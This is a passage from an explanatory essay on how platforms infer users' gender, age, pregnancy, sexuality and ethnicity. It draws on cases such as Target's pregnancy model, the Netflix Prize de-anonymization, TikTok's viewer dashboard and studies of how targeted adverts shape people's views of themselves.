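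A wrong gender label also tends to hurt more than a wrong hobby label. People change hobbies easily, but gender affects how almost everyone addresses and treats a person. A straight man who gets adverts for women's shoes may find it funny, but a trans woman whom a company labels male has probably been called a man by relatives, officials and strangers, some of whom meant to hurt her. The label may undo a little of her years of work to be recognised as a woman. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people about software that classifies gender automatically. The interviewees were overwhelmingly negative about it, and some expected misgendering by a machine to feel worse than misgendering by a person. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common this reaction is, but they weaken the argument that people shouldn't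 feel judged by software because no human holds the opinion.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues argue that misgendering can damage self-esteem and confidence and add to social stigma. They base this claim on other research, since their own survey measured how often Twitter was wrong about users' gender, not how users felt afterwards. Platforms still infer gender. Reddit, for example, says in its July 2026 privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, that it infers "attributes such as age range, gender, and/or preferred language(s)".

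### When a wrong age costs something

A wrong gender label mostly changes the ads and recommendations a user sees, but a wrong age label can block access to part of the service. Platforms used to accept whatever birth date a user entered, so any 13-year-old could lie. Governments now want stricter checks. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social networks in December 2025, and Britain announced on 7 December 2026 that its own ban would begin in May 2027. Large platforms now estimate age from behaviour, and they wrongly classify some adults as underage.

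In August 2025, YouTube began inferring whether users in the United States are adults or minors. Its system uses their watch histories (Fortune, 2026), and the company said it would also consider searches and account age. An adult misclassified as a minor loses access to age-restricted videos, stops getting personalised adverts, and gets break reminders and limits on repeated viewing of some kinds of video. To reverse the decision, the adult has to supply a government ID, a credit card or a selfie. YouTube said the method had worked well in other countries but gave no error rate. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition against it. Some feared that adults who watch cartoons or video games would be mistaken for minors, and many more did not want to link an identity document to their viewing history.

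Meta extended age estimation on Instagram worldwide on 9 November 2026. According to Daily Pioneer's *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify teenagers worldwide* (2026), its software scans posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and school grades, and overrides an adult birth date if it finds enough of them. Fortune reports that it also uses what people like and linger over, who their friends are and when they log in, since someone who is offline during school hours is probably at school. But a teacher who posts about her Year 9 class and never opens Instagram during lessons would supply two of these clues.

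Instagram moves people it takes for teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default, restrict who can send messages and filter content. A private account could hurt an adult photographer, for example, who finds clients through public posts. Users under 16 also need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, as EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) notes, a rule that makes little sense for an adult misclassified as under 16. An adult can contest the estimate by proving their age, for example with an identity document or a video selfie. Meta launched the age checks without accuracy data, according to eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*.

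The objections to Instagram's system have centred on photographs. Meta also scans pictures and videos for visual clues such as height and bone structure, mainly to find children under 13. The trade publication Biometric Update accused the company of calling biometric age checks unsafe and then collecting biometric data itself. Meta later corrected its announcement to state that its software does not use biometric data, create facial fingerprints or identify who is in a photo. The disagreement may partly be about what "biometric" means. Measuring someone's apparent bone structure does not identify them, but many people would be surprised to learn that a company does this to their photos.

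Reddit announced its own worldwide system for estimating users' ages on 7 December 2026. The system first uses how long an account and its email address have been active, then posts, comments and subscriptions if necessary (Sanders, 2026, *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement*). Someone it classes as a teenager cannot receive chat requests, see adult content or turn off Safe Search. When the model cannot determine an age range, Reddit asks for confirmation through the Apple or Google app store, or for a selfie or identity document, which goes to an outside company, Persona.

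The complaints that Sanders collected came largely from people who thought their age was obvious. One frequented parenting forums and a forum for software engineers with at least six years' experience. Another had held the same account for 15 years and pointed out that a minor would have had to open it before the age of three. Both understandably found Reddit's demand for proof of age absurd, but they may have misread it. Reddit asks for proof when its model's prediction is uncertain as well as when it predicts a teenager, and users cannot easily tell which prompted the request. An old account is also imperfect evidence of age, because people sell accounts and pass them on. Like the Amazon screenshots, the complaints come from people who chose to post, so they show what people object to but not how many adults Reddit got wrong.

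Reddit could answer that second question but has not. Its announcement gives no rate of misclassified adults, according to GeekRadar's *Reddit expands teen restrictions worldwide* (2026), which also describes the appeal. A user fills in a form asking Reddit to reset the account's status and then verifies their age if asked. The result applies only to that account, so somebody with two accounts may have to verify twice. People often open a second Reddit account to ask about an illness or a divorce without using their usual name. A new account has almost no history, so it is probably the hardest kind for the model to classify. Reddit may therefore be most likely to ask for proof of age on the accounts whose users most want to be anonymous.

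Chat assistants raise the same problem. OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026, and *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presents the system as a way both to protect teenagers and to "treat adults like adults". But the predictions change as OpenAI gathers more evidence. According to its help pages, an adult who has used the ordinary version may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens and then has to verify their age through Persona to move back.

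### Where to draw the line

A company that estimates age has to decide how sure it must be before it restricts an account. If *p* is the estimated probability that the user is under 18, restricting the account makes sense when

*p* × (cost of missing a teenager) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of restricting an adult)

If the company considers it nine times as bad to miss a teenager as to restrict an adult, it should restrict every account with more than a 10% probability of belonging to a teenager. About nine in ten of the accounts just over that line belong to adults. The company would knowingly restrict those adults, and it would be right to do so if it has weighed the two errors correctly.

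Meta may not weigh the two kinds of error correctly, because their consequences for the company are unequal. In August 2026 it agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with 48 US states and several other jurisdictions over harm to young users, and promised better technology for finding teenagers who give adult birth dates. A company faces no comparable penalty for mistaking an adult for a teenager. One would therefore expect Meta to classify users as teenagers on weaker evidence than a neutral party would require, but only published error rates could show whether it does.

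Academic researchers built a model to tell adolescents from adults by their public Reddit activity. It recognised 89% of the adolescents in its test set but mistook 37% of the adults for adolescents. Reddit has much more information about each account, so its own model is probably much better. But the researchers' test set contained more adolescents than adults, whereas Reddit says that only a small percentage of its users are under 18. Even a small error rate among that many adults could produce more wrong "under 18" labels than right ones, as it did for the imaginary store's new parents.

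The child-safety case for age prediction holds despite these numbers. A declared birth date does not protect teenagers who lie about their age, and the harms they face, such as sexual messages from adult strangers, can be grave and lasting, whereas a wrongly restricted adult loses some features until an appeal succeeds. Prediction also spares most adults the worse alternative of asking everybody for identification. Reddit expects the vast majority of its users to notice no change. Anyone who rejects both prediction and universal checks has to accept weaker protection for children or find some other way to establish age. Meta favours leaving this to the app stores, which can pass on an age range without a name or birth date.

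That is a strong argument for estimating age, but companies should still count their mistakes. Each could publish how many adults it restricts, how many appeal and how many succeed, without giving teenagers much help in evading the system. The claim that an adult's loss is temporary is also weaker when the appeal requires a face or a passport. Persona says it takes no more than three days to delete the personal information that Reddit users in Australia submit, Biometric Update reported in 2025. Some users don't believe such promises, and those who refuse to submit anything for that reason stay restricted indefinitely.

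### Whether a wrong profile hides the user

Some privacy-minded users are pleased when a company's profile of them is wrong. A childless man of 50 who is labelled a mother of 28 may conclude that the company knows little about him, and prefer to leave the mistake uncorrected rather than reveal the truth. *Obfuscation* (2015), by Finn Brunton and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, defends deliberately adding misleading information as a way to hide. Nissenbaum also helped create AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advert in the background so that the clicks reveal nothing about the user's tastes.

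Errors can even protect people whom a system labels correctly. Most of the imaginary store's "new parent" labels were wrong, so Ana could plausibly deny hers. Survey researchers have used the same principle since the 1960s. In one version, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal the respondent's true answer. An adult whom Reddit labels a teenager benefits more directly, at least in the European Union, where the company switches off personalised advertising on teen accounts, according to PPC Land. Someone who never uses Reddit's chat or adult forums might sensibly keep the wrong label for privacy.

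But the records behind a false label remain, as they do when a user deletes an Amazon note, and a better model may later draw the right conclusion from them. AdNauseam, to the extent that it works, protects people by corrupting the records.

Deniability also depends on other people knowing how unreliable the labels are. The survey respondent is safe because everyone knows about the coin. Amazon wrote its notes as plain statements, without estimating how likely each was to be true. If a man's wife sees adverts for a gay dating service on the family computer, he will have to explain them whether or not the inference behind them was correct. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a false label could be as dangerous as a true one.

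The wrong label may also lead the user to give up more privacy than an accurate one would have. The software engineer on Reddit had kept his or her legal identity separate from the account while Reddit's guess about age was right. Once Reddit doubted the engineer's age, the engineer could regain full access only by having an app store confirm it or by showing Persona a face or an identity document.

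## The objection that the label reveals what was never disclosed

A man whose wife sees adverts for a gay dating service can honestly deny the label if it is false, but if it is true, he has to lie to her or tell her something he had meant to tell her later, or never. Users who are correctly labelled in this way complain that the system inferred something they chose not to tell it.

People may want to keep a fact private without being ashamed of it. Many women wait about twelve weeks to announce a pregnancy, because most miscarriages happen before then, and they may tell a sister long before they tell an employer. If a shop's mailing reveals the pregnancy first, the woman no longer decides who hears the news or when. This loss of control is the concern in the title of a 2012 Justia Verdict law column, *Should Target Tell Your Loved Ones You Are Pregnant, Or Should You?*

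Some users also object to a company inferring the fact at all, even if nobody else learns it. The best-known cases combine this objection with a fear that other people will find out, and the two call for different remedies.

### How a correct inference gets out

Even if a company never shares its inferences about a user, it can reveal them through recommendations and adverts on screens that other people see. A woman who watches lesbian romances late at night may find a row of them recommended on the living-room television when her parents visit. Someone who picks up a shared tablet may also see adverts chosen for another member of the household.

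People also show their recommendations to others on purpose, for example by posting a screenshot of suggested films. For *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, two researchers tested how much an analyst could learn from such a list. They generated 20 suggestions for each user in several public collections of ratings, trained software on users whose gender, age or occupation they knew, and had it guess these traits for the rest. In one scenario the analyst saw only which items were on the list. In the most generous one, the analyst also held the histories of up to 90% of the other users. Their results for the film collection MovieLens look impressive until one compares them with a program that always gives the most common answer:

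| Trait | Always the most common answer | Seeing only the list | Also holding other users' histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72% right | 71% | 76% |
| Age (7 brackets) | 35% | 35% | 47% |
| Occupation (21 groups) | 13% | 13% | 21% |

A stranger who sees only a user's film suggestions learns almost nothing, on average, about that user's demographics. An analyst who also has other people's histories learns something, but the companies that hold such histories usually have the user's own as well. Averages can hide individual cases, and anyone could guess at a user's sexuality from a list of 20 lesbian romances. The adverts a person sees probably reveal more than film suggestions do.

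Companies also buy and sell personal information. In *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a *New York Times* article, Duhigg (2012) reported that the American retailer Target could buy data about customers' ethnicity, job history, political leanings, bankruptcies and divorces. Target would not say which of these it bought. Some of this data, such as bankruptcies, is public record, but a political leaning may be another company's guess. Either way, Target may have information that a customer chose not to give it.

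### The Target pregnancy story

Target's marketers wanted to reach expectant mothers before the birth, because birth records are usually public and other retailers start advertising once a baby arrives. According to Duhigg, they asked a statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could identify a pregnant customer "even if she didn't want us to know". Pole began with women who had shared their due dates by joining Target's baby-shower registry. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and often stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Using purchases of about 25 products, he could give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date. He applied the model to Target's regular female shoppers and got a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

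Duhigg then tells the story that made the article famous. A man took coupons for baby clothes and cribs into a Target near Minneapolis. The company had posted them to his daughter, who was still at school, and he demanded to know whether it was encouraging her to get pregnant. The manager apologised, and phoned a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had learned from his daughter that she was due in August.

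The model is well documented. Pole described the project at a public conference in 2010 and spoke to Duhigg on the record. The only source for the story about the father is an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation, and Duhigg names neither the family nor the manager. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies but refused to identify any, so its denial does little to settle the matter.

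Retellings made the story sound more certain and added details. *Forbes* ran it under a headline announcing that Target had worked out the pregnancy before the father did, and a Justia Verdict column treated it as fact within two weeks. Harford (2014), in the otherwise sceptical article *Big Data*, wrote that Target had analysed the girl's purchases of unscented wipes and magnesium supplements, although Duhigg never says what she bought.

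Even if the visit took place, it does not show that the model chose her coupons. *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant* (2020), an essay republished by the AI Incident Database, points out that a maternity booklet sent to customers at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers whose fathers didn't know. The data analyst Kaiser Fung told Harford that nobody hears about the women who received such coupons and weren't pregnant. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports similar doubts from Eric Siegel, who had introduced Pole to Duhigg. Siegel calls the link between the model and the coupons unsubstantiated.

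Piatetsky also relays the argument that the father should have noticed nothing odd, because Target hid its baby adverts among unrelated ones. This argument seems weaker, because Duhigg places the father's visit about a year after Pole built the model and does not say whether Target had started hiding the adverts by then.

The way Target hid its baby adverts is more revealing than the story about the father. An unnamed executive told Duhigg that some women had reacted badly to the baby offers, so Target put a lawn mower next to the nappies and wineglasses next to the infant clothes. The executive said women used the coupons as long as they thought everyone on their street had received the same ones. Fung suspects that Target mixed its offers because it knew many recipients weren't pregnant, and both explanations could be true. A mixed booklet protects the daughter by giving her father less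 reason to ask questions. But it also stops customers from noticing that Target has inferred something about them, which is worse for anyone who objects to the inference itself.

In Duhigg's version, the father learned of the pregnancy from his daughter after the coupons prompted him to ask her. An inference can force a disclosure even when the evidence for it is poor, because the person then has to answer a question she would not otherwise have faced.

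### Netflix's anonymous ratings

In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could substantially improve its film recommendations, and published data for contestants to use. The data contained over 100 million ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, according to the law firm Proskauer's note *Netflix sued for largest voluntary privacy breach to date* (2009). Netflix had replaced each name with a number.

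Replacing names with numbers gave little protection because people's tastes differ so much. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that the vast majority of records had no similar record in the collection. Their method starts with a few films that a person is known to have rated and the approximate dates of the ratings. Software scores every anonymous record by how well it fits these facts and accepts the best match if it fits well enough.

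A simple calculation shows why so little information is enough. Suppose that one subscriber in 100 gave a particular film a particular rating within the same few weeks. If four such facts are independent of one another, the number of people expected to fit all four by chance is

500,000 × (1/100)⁴ = 0.005

so anyone who fits is almost certainly the right person. Tastes are not really independent, since people who like one war film tend to like others, but rarely rated films narrow the search faster than this. EPIC's *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns* (2010), from an American privacy group, puts the requirement at six films for 99% of subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched the records to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database and so identified the Netflix records of known users, including their apparent political preferences.

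In December 2009 an Ohio mother, suing as Jane Doe, joined three other subscribers in a class action against Netflix. She feared that people would infer from her ratings that she was a lesbian, which she did not want known, and that she would lose her livelihood and her children would lose their peaceful life in their community. Courthouse News Service's *Class Accuses Netflix of Willful Data Breach* reports that the plaintiffs called this danger the "Brokeback Mountain Factor", after the film about two male lovers, and that their complaint said a viewing record might also reveal things such as adultery, alcoholism and domestic violence.

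Netflix published a record without labelling Doe a lesbian or telling anyone that she was. A stranger would have had to match that record to her name before inferring her orientation from it. According to Proskauer's summary of the complaint, the release "has and/or will" allow this, which leaves open whether anyone had done it. Doe's fear was reasonable after Narayanan and Shmatikov's results, but the case documents only a risk of exposure. A rule forbidding companies to infer sexual orientation would not have helped her, because the risk came from Netflix publishing the record.

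Netflix settled the suit and in March 2010 dropped a second contest, which would have added demographic details to the ratings. No court decided whether making it possible to infer a fact counts as revealing it. Mithal (2010), an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, closed the agency's inquiry without deciding whether Netflix had broken the law.

### TikTok's list of viewers

Wells and Tau's *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *TikTok Tracked Users Who Watched Gay Content, Prompting Employee Complaints* (2023), described users' exposure to TikTok's own staff. According to Metro Weekly's summary, *TikTok Monitored Users Who Watched LGBT Content*, TikTok sorted videos into topics, including "LGBT", and into clusters with names such as "alt female" and "coastal, white-collar male". Employees could use an internal dashboard to see the ID numbers of users who had watched videos on a topic,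 and could look up an ID number to find that user's clusters. Staff in China sometimes controlled who had access.

TikTok employees in the United States, Britain and Australia complained to executives in 2020 and 2021 because they feared that a colleague might steal the list or blackmail people on it. The company restricted access in 2021. In 2022 it deleted the dashboard and moved the data to its American subsidiary, where fewer people could reach it. Metro Weekly mentions no case of blackmail.

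TikTok denied inferring anybody's orientation. Its spokeswoman argued that watching gay-themed videos shows an interest, and that people who watch baking videos aren't necessarily bakers. That is a fair point about the evidence, but on TikTok's account the list held observed data and left the inference to whoever read it. The Advocate readily made that inference in *TikTok Tracked When Users Watched Gay Content*, calling the dashboard "an internal list of gay users", and a blackmailer could do the same without stronger evidence.

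In a July 2024 court filing, the US Justice Department later made a wider accusation. It alleged that a search tool in Lark, the internal messaging system of TikTok and its parent company ByteDance, let staff in the US and China gather users' views on subjects such as abortion and religion (Hadero and Tucker, 2024, *TikTok sent sensitive data on U.S. users to parent company ByteDance*). TikTok answered that the government had never proved its claims. The filing concerns what staff could collect, and is much weaker evidence that they used it against anyone.

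### Whether the inference itself bothers people

All three cases involve a possible audience (a father, the public or a colleague), so they cannot show how people would react to an inference that stayed inside the company. Kim, Barasz and John came closer to testing this in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019). They first asked people to rate ways companies use personal information to choose adverts. Two practices stood out as unacceptable: using information obtained on another website, and using information the company had inferred rather than information the person had stated.

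*Ads That Don't Overstep* (2018), an article for managers, reports an experiment in which participants filled in an online profile and then all saw the same advert. One group read that the site had chosen the advert using information they had provided about themselves. Another read that it had used information it had inferred about them, and a control group read no explanation. People who read about an inference were 17% less interested in buying than the other two groups.

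Nobody was watching the participants, and the notice named no embarrassing or mistaken trait. The word "inferred" was apparently enough to put some people off, which supports those who say they object to the inference itself. But the notice's vagueness may explain part of the effect. Readers who aren't told what the site inferred can imagine the worst, and a notice that explained a harmless guess might have put off fewer people. Interest in buying is also an indirect measure of how wronged people feel. A 17% drop could come from mild distaste among many participants or strong distaste among a few.

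The control group, which was not told why it saw the ad, was as interested as the group that had supplied the information, so the advertiser lost no sales by giving no explanation. Target likewise found that pregnant women would use its coupons for baby products if it placed them beside ads for unrelated goods such as lawn mowers, which hid the targeting.

In a parallel experiment, interest fell by 24% when the notice mentioned clicks on a third-party site, but not when it mentioned clicks on the site participants had just used. In a field test on a loyalty programme's website, telling customers that a recommendation was based on their clicks there raised its click-through rate by 11%. People therefore seem to accept that a shop learns from what they do in it, even though they never stated their preferences. They are warier when the information comes from elsewhere or when the company says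 it has drawn conclusions about them.

### Whether acting amounts to telling

Defenders of profiling can reply that users did disclose these things, by acting where a company kept records. A reader made this argument in a comment on Blattman (2012), *And here I waste all my time predicting outbreaks of violence*, a blog post about the Target story. The reader said that a woman who buys a crib does so in front of dozens of people, perhaps including acquaintances, and asked how it could be worse for a computer to notice and send her some coupons.

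The reply is fairly strong for a crib, because a shopper who wants to keep a pregnancy quiet knows not to buy one in front of a neighbour. It is much weaker for unscented lotion, because the neighbour would think nothing of it. Target could connect the lotion to pregnancy only because, unlike the people in the queue, it had linked months of her purchases to one customer number and compared them with other women's.

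Choosing to reveal one thing also doesn't mean choosing to reveal everything connected to it. In a footnote about Netflix, Mithal notes that customers who rate some films in public may still want to keep the rest of their viewing private. The subscribers whom Narayanan and Shmatikov identified had posted some opinions under their names, but those posts did not disclose their politics.

Before saying that someone disclosed a fact by her behaviour, one should be able to show that she knew a company was recording the behaviour and had some idea of what it implied. Whether the company may infer the fact anyway is a separate moral question, since people learn plenty from accents and limps that nobody meant to tell them. Users often know, at least roughly, that they are being recorded, but it is harder to show that they know what their behaviour implies.

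### What people can foresee

Pew's survey showed that most people expect platforms to be able to guess traits such as their politics, but people are much less likely to know which of their actions will reveal those traits. In the 2013 study of Facebook Likes, fewer than 5% of the users the model identified as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. Most of the evidence came from ordinary pages that many straight people also liked.

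Weak evidence of this sort adds up quickly. Suppose that 2% of a store's customers are pregnant, and that each of several products is three times as common in a pregnant woman's basket as in anyone else's. After she has bought *n* of them, the odds that she is pregnant are

(0.02 / 0.98) × 3ⁿ

One purchase that is more common among pregnant customers raises the probability that a customer is pregnant from 2% to about 6%, which is hardly worth acting on. Three raise it to 36% and five to 83%. These figures assume that the purchases are independent apart from the pregnancy. Someone who buys unscented lotion for sensitive skin probably buys unscented soap too, so the real figures would be lower. No single purchase reveals that the customer is pregnant, and she would have to know the store's model to see which one led the store to label her as pregnant.

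A customer whom Target labelled as pregnant could not know what other customers had disclosed. Target could treat buying lotion as a sign of pregnancy because women on its registry had agreed to share their due dates, and this exposed women who had shared nothing. People can also be unaware of what their wording reveals. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, describes a Reddit post about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred from the phrase that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. A local may not know that the phrase is unusual.

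It gets harder to foresee what records will reveal as they age, because somebody may later combine them with data or methods that did not exist when the records were made. Netflix's subscribers were rating films in 2005 and earlier, before the contest existed. The company consulted computer scientists and altered some of the data to make identification harder. *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, says that other experts seemed surprised at how easily Narayanan and Shmatikov identified subscribers, and does not blame Netflix for the first release. If the experts were surprised, the subscribers can hardly have consented to this result by rating films.

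A user may also foresee the inference but be wrong about who can see it. Someone who watches dozens of gay-themed videos on TikTok can reasonably expect the feed to show him more of them. He is much less likely to expect that an employee abroad can open a dashboard that lists his ID number among the viewers of such videos. The reply that he disclosed his interest by watching may answer a complaint about the feed, but it doesn't answer a complaint about the employee's access.

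The company can usually foresee what a user's behaviour reveals much better than she can, because it built the model and can test it. It could tell her what it is about to infer and ask before using the inference. Target's experience and the experiments on adverts suggest that it would lose some sales by asking, so few companies are likely to do this voluntarily.

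## The objection to being sorted and judged

A user might object to a company's inference about her even if the company asked first, got it right and showed the result to nobody else. She might dislike being grouped with people she doesn't think she resembles, or dislike what the category implies about her. Either complaint can arise without the other. A vegetarian may resent a run of adverts for yoga holidays because the advertiser seems to have inferred everything else about her from one fact, though there is nothing insulting about yoga. A man whom a shop classes as a bargain hunter may agree that he is one and still dislike hearing it.

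### Reading a verdict into adverts

The media scholar Taina Bucher collected complaints of both sorts for *The algorithmic imaginary* (Bucher, 2016). Over nine months from October 2014, she searched Twitter for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm. She contacted 47 of the people who made them, and 25 answered her questions by email.

Kayla, a 23-year-old student in New York, had posted on Facebook about being broke and single, cancelled a gym membership, and looked at nursery decorations for a baby shower gift. Facebook then suggested dating apps and pregnancy apps side by side. She tweeted that Facebook seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". Facebook was wrong about the pregnancy, but she had said herself that she was single and broke. As Bucher puts it, such inferences may seem right and still feel wrong, because nobody likes to be reminded of being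 broke.

Facebook may never have judged Kayla the way she thought it had. Advertisers choose their own audiences, so the companies behind a dating app and a pregnancy app could both have shown her adverts without knowing about each other. Kayla saw the adverts together and came up with the description herself.

Shannon, a career counsellor in her forties, usually got adverts for wrinkle cream and fat loss, which an advertiser could send her knowing only her age and sex. She called them slightly offensive because they made "assumptions about me, which I don't like to think are true", though she did not say the assumptions were false. A wrong guess about her age bothered her less. When she blogged about the singer Taylor Swift and began to get adverts meant for younger people, she was amused.

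Bucher's term "algorithmic imaginary" covers the ways people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms, and what they do as a result. She does not mean that these ideas are delusions. Lena, who grew up in rural Texas and voted Democrat in New York, was annoyed by a feed full of conservative posts from old schoolmates, so she posted more about the Democrats to counter it. By acting on her idea of how Facebook had classified her, she changed the data it held about her and probably made herself look more partisan.

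Bucher recruited people who had already tweeted about the algorithm, so her interviews cannot show how common these feelings are, but they do show that people can know how profiling works and still feel judged. Kozlowska (2021), a sociologist at Microsoft who summarised the study, observes that people know machines don't judge, yet can react to them much as they would to a person. This describes how people feel, and it is harder to say whether anyone has actually judged Shannon.

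### Adverts as implied labels

Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) found in *An Audience of One* that ordinary people read an advert as a description of themselves if they believe the advertiser chose it because of their behaviour. This suggests that Kayla and Shannon were not unusually sensitive.

In one experiment, 188 students spent ten minutes online and then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which offered "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers falsely told some students that the advert was based on their browsing and others that it was based on their age and gender, and gave the rest no sign of targeting. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), the students who thought the advert was based on their browsing were more likely to say it suggested they had sophisticated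 tastes in food. They were also more interested in buying a discount coupon, averaging 4.18 on a seven-point scale against 3.56 for the students given no sign of targeting. The students told about age and gender averaged 3.39, so believing the advert was targeted was not enough to produce the effect.

Three more experiments tested whether such adverts also changed people's views of themselves. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* gives these averages, also out of seven:

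| Advert | What participants rated | Believed it reflected their behaviour | Believed it was untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury watch (197 people) | How sophisticated they were | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Environmentally friendly speaker | How green they were | 4.71 | 4.44 |
| Hot chocolate for staying in (the participants, among 269 adults, with little interest in the outdoors) | How outdoorsy they were | 2.23 | 3.71 |

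The shift also affected behaviour. People who thought they were shown the "green" advert because of their online behaviour became more interested in giving to an environmental charity, the researchers write in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*. They compare this to an older finding that donors who are called charitable are more likely to give again.

A label had to be plausible to change how participants saw themselves. An advert for hot chocolate for outdoor use did not make participants who disliked the outdoors feel outdoorsy, whether or not they believed it was targeted at them. The advert for staying in, which suited them, changed their view of themselves the most. Oetting's *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* quotes the researchers' conclusion that an accurate advert can make such people feel even less fond of outdoor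 activities. A true label can therefore strengthen the trait it describes, even when nobody else sees it.

This is good evidence that a profile does more than record a person, but weaker evidence that it harms her. The labels were mostly flattering, and B&T's *Are Targeted Ads Impacting Our Self Esteem?* quotes the researchers' caveat that negative labels had minimal impact in earlier studies. The suggestion that she was broke may have hurt Kayla without making her think of herself as any poorer. The experiments also measured people's views soon after one advert. A year of similar adverts could have a much larger effect, or people could stop noticing them.

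These students also responded better to an advert when they learned why they were seeing it, whereas the word "inferred" put people off in *Ads That Don't Overstep*. This is probably because Summers and colleagues told the students that the advert was based on their browsing, and because the advert implied a compliment.

### Identity on TikTok

Feeds sort people far more often than adverts do, and users can see the categories forming. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users about how they thought the For You page, the app's main feed, treated different kinds of people. Many believed the algorithm worked something like a kitchen strainer, holding back videos connected with certain races, bodies, disabilities, classes and sexualities and letting the rest through. The researchers call this the identity strainer theory, and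 use "algorithmic privilege" for the position of users whose identities pass through easily.

Interviews cannot establish that TikTok does any of this, but the users had some grounds for suspicion. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (Smith, Jayne and Burke, 2022) reports that TikTok apologised in 2020 for quietly limiting the reach of some LGBTQ content.

Simpson and Semaan (2021) interviewed 16 LGBTQ users for *For You, or For"You"?* and found that the same feed both affirmed their identities and violated them. A Black college student told them that TikTok had put her on "gay TikTok", where she wanted to be, but that nearly everyone there was white (University of Colorado Boulder, *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok*). The label was accurate, but she did not recognise herself in the content that came with it.

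A feed can produce this result without any rule about race. Suppose that 1,000 people watch gay videos and 100 of them are Black. If 60% of the Black viewers and 10% of the others like a video by a Black creator, it gets 60 + 90 = 150 likes. If 30% of all the viewers like a video by a white creator, it gets 300. A feed that ranks videos by their popularity within the group will put the white creator's video first, though the student is twice as likely to enjoy the Black creator's. Real systems also use each person's own history, which would help her over time, but a new user has little history.

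TikTok could serve a Black gay student better by sorting users more finely, with a category for Black gay students and perhaps a narrower one for those who like comedy. That would satisfy someone who finds the existing categories too broad. Someone who objects to being categorized at all would like it less, because TikTok would have to learn more about her to place her in a narrower category. Users who make the same complaint, "that isn't me", can therefore want opposite things.

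*We're not all construction workers* (2024) describes users who wanted a more detailed picture of themselves. The study drew on interviews with 19 Latino TikTok users and a survey of 59, who found that stereotypes interrupted feeds they otherwise enjoyed. The researchers also had to choose a category name, "Latine diaspora", and conceded that "no label could fully encompass everyone's identities and experiences". Any study of a group has to sort people, as does any service that recommends things to them, but TikTok's users don't get the kind of explanation that the researchers could give their readers.

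Some users instead try to change how the app categorises them. Participants in Karizat and colleagues' study changed what they did on the app so that its picture of them would match their own. Simpson's interviewees felt that a stray click, or a few seconds too long on the wrong video, could remake their feed, so they never relaxed. This harmed them even if they overestimated the effect of one click, because they could no longer watch something out of curiosity without wondering how the app would then categorise them. Heggestad, in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, argues that the popular "TikTok thinks I'm gay" stories, which others read as self-discovery, are partly stories about being categorised. Lee and colleagues found users who liked seeing their many sides reflected in the feed, and whether users object may depend largely on how many of their sides it shows.

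### Facebook's "ethnic affinity" and Netflix's posters

In October 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", with categories for African Americans, Asian Americans and Hispanics. It also reported that Facebook had approved a housing advert that did so. American law forbids housing adverts that discriminate by race. Facebook replied that ethnic affinity was not the same as race. It said it did not ask members for their race and assigned affinities based on the pages and posts they engaged with. It also said its policies prohibited discrimination and that the categories helped advertisers reach people with relevant messages.

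The distinction between an affinity and a race is partly valid. In Pew's 2018 survey, 39% of users Facebook had assigned such an affinity said they did not belong to the group. But 57% said they did, so a landlord who excluded the category would have turned away many Black house-hunters, without asking anyone's race, because Facebook had labeled them correctly.

Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using these categories for housing, jobs and credit. A year later, ProPublica was again able to buy housing adverts that used them. Facebook called this a failure of enforcement, and in 2020 it removed the categories altogether. The dispute continued because models can sort people by race without a category for it. Smith and colleagues note that in June 2022 the company settled a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing adverts aimed at lookalike audiences, which the department said discriminated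 by race and sex.

Some Netflix members have complained about the images the service uses to advertise titles to them. Netflix keeps several images for many of its titles and picks one for each member. Its engineers explained in 2017 that someone who watches romances might see the couple from *Good Will Hunting*, while someone who watches comedies might see Robin Williams. In October 2018 the writer Stacia L. Brown, who is Black, asked whether other Black members were being shown images of Black actors. Netflix had advertised the film *Like Father* to her with a picture of two Black actors who had only a few lines, although the film's stars, Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, are white. Other members posted similar examples.

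Netflix answered that it cannot use members' race, gender or ethnicity because it does not ask for them, and that it personalises images by viewing history alone. Even if this is true, the complaint may still be valid, because viewing history can be a proxy for race.

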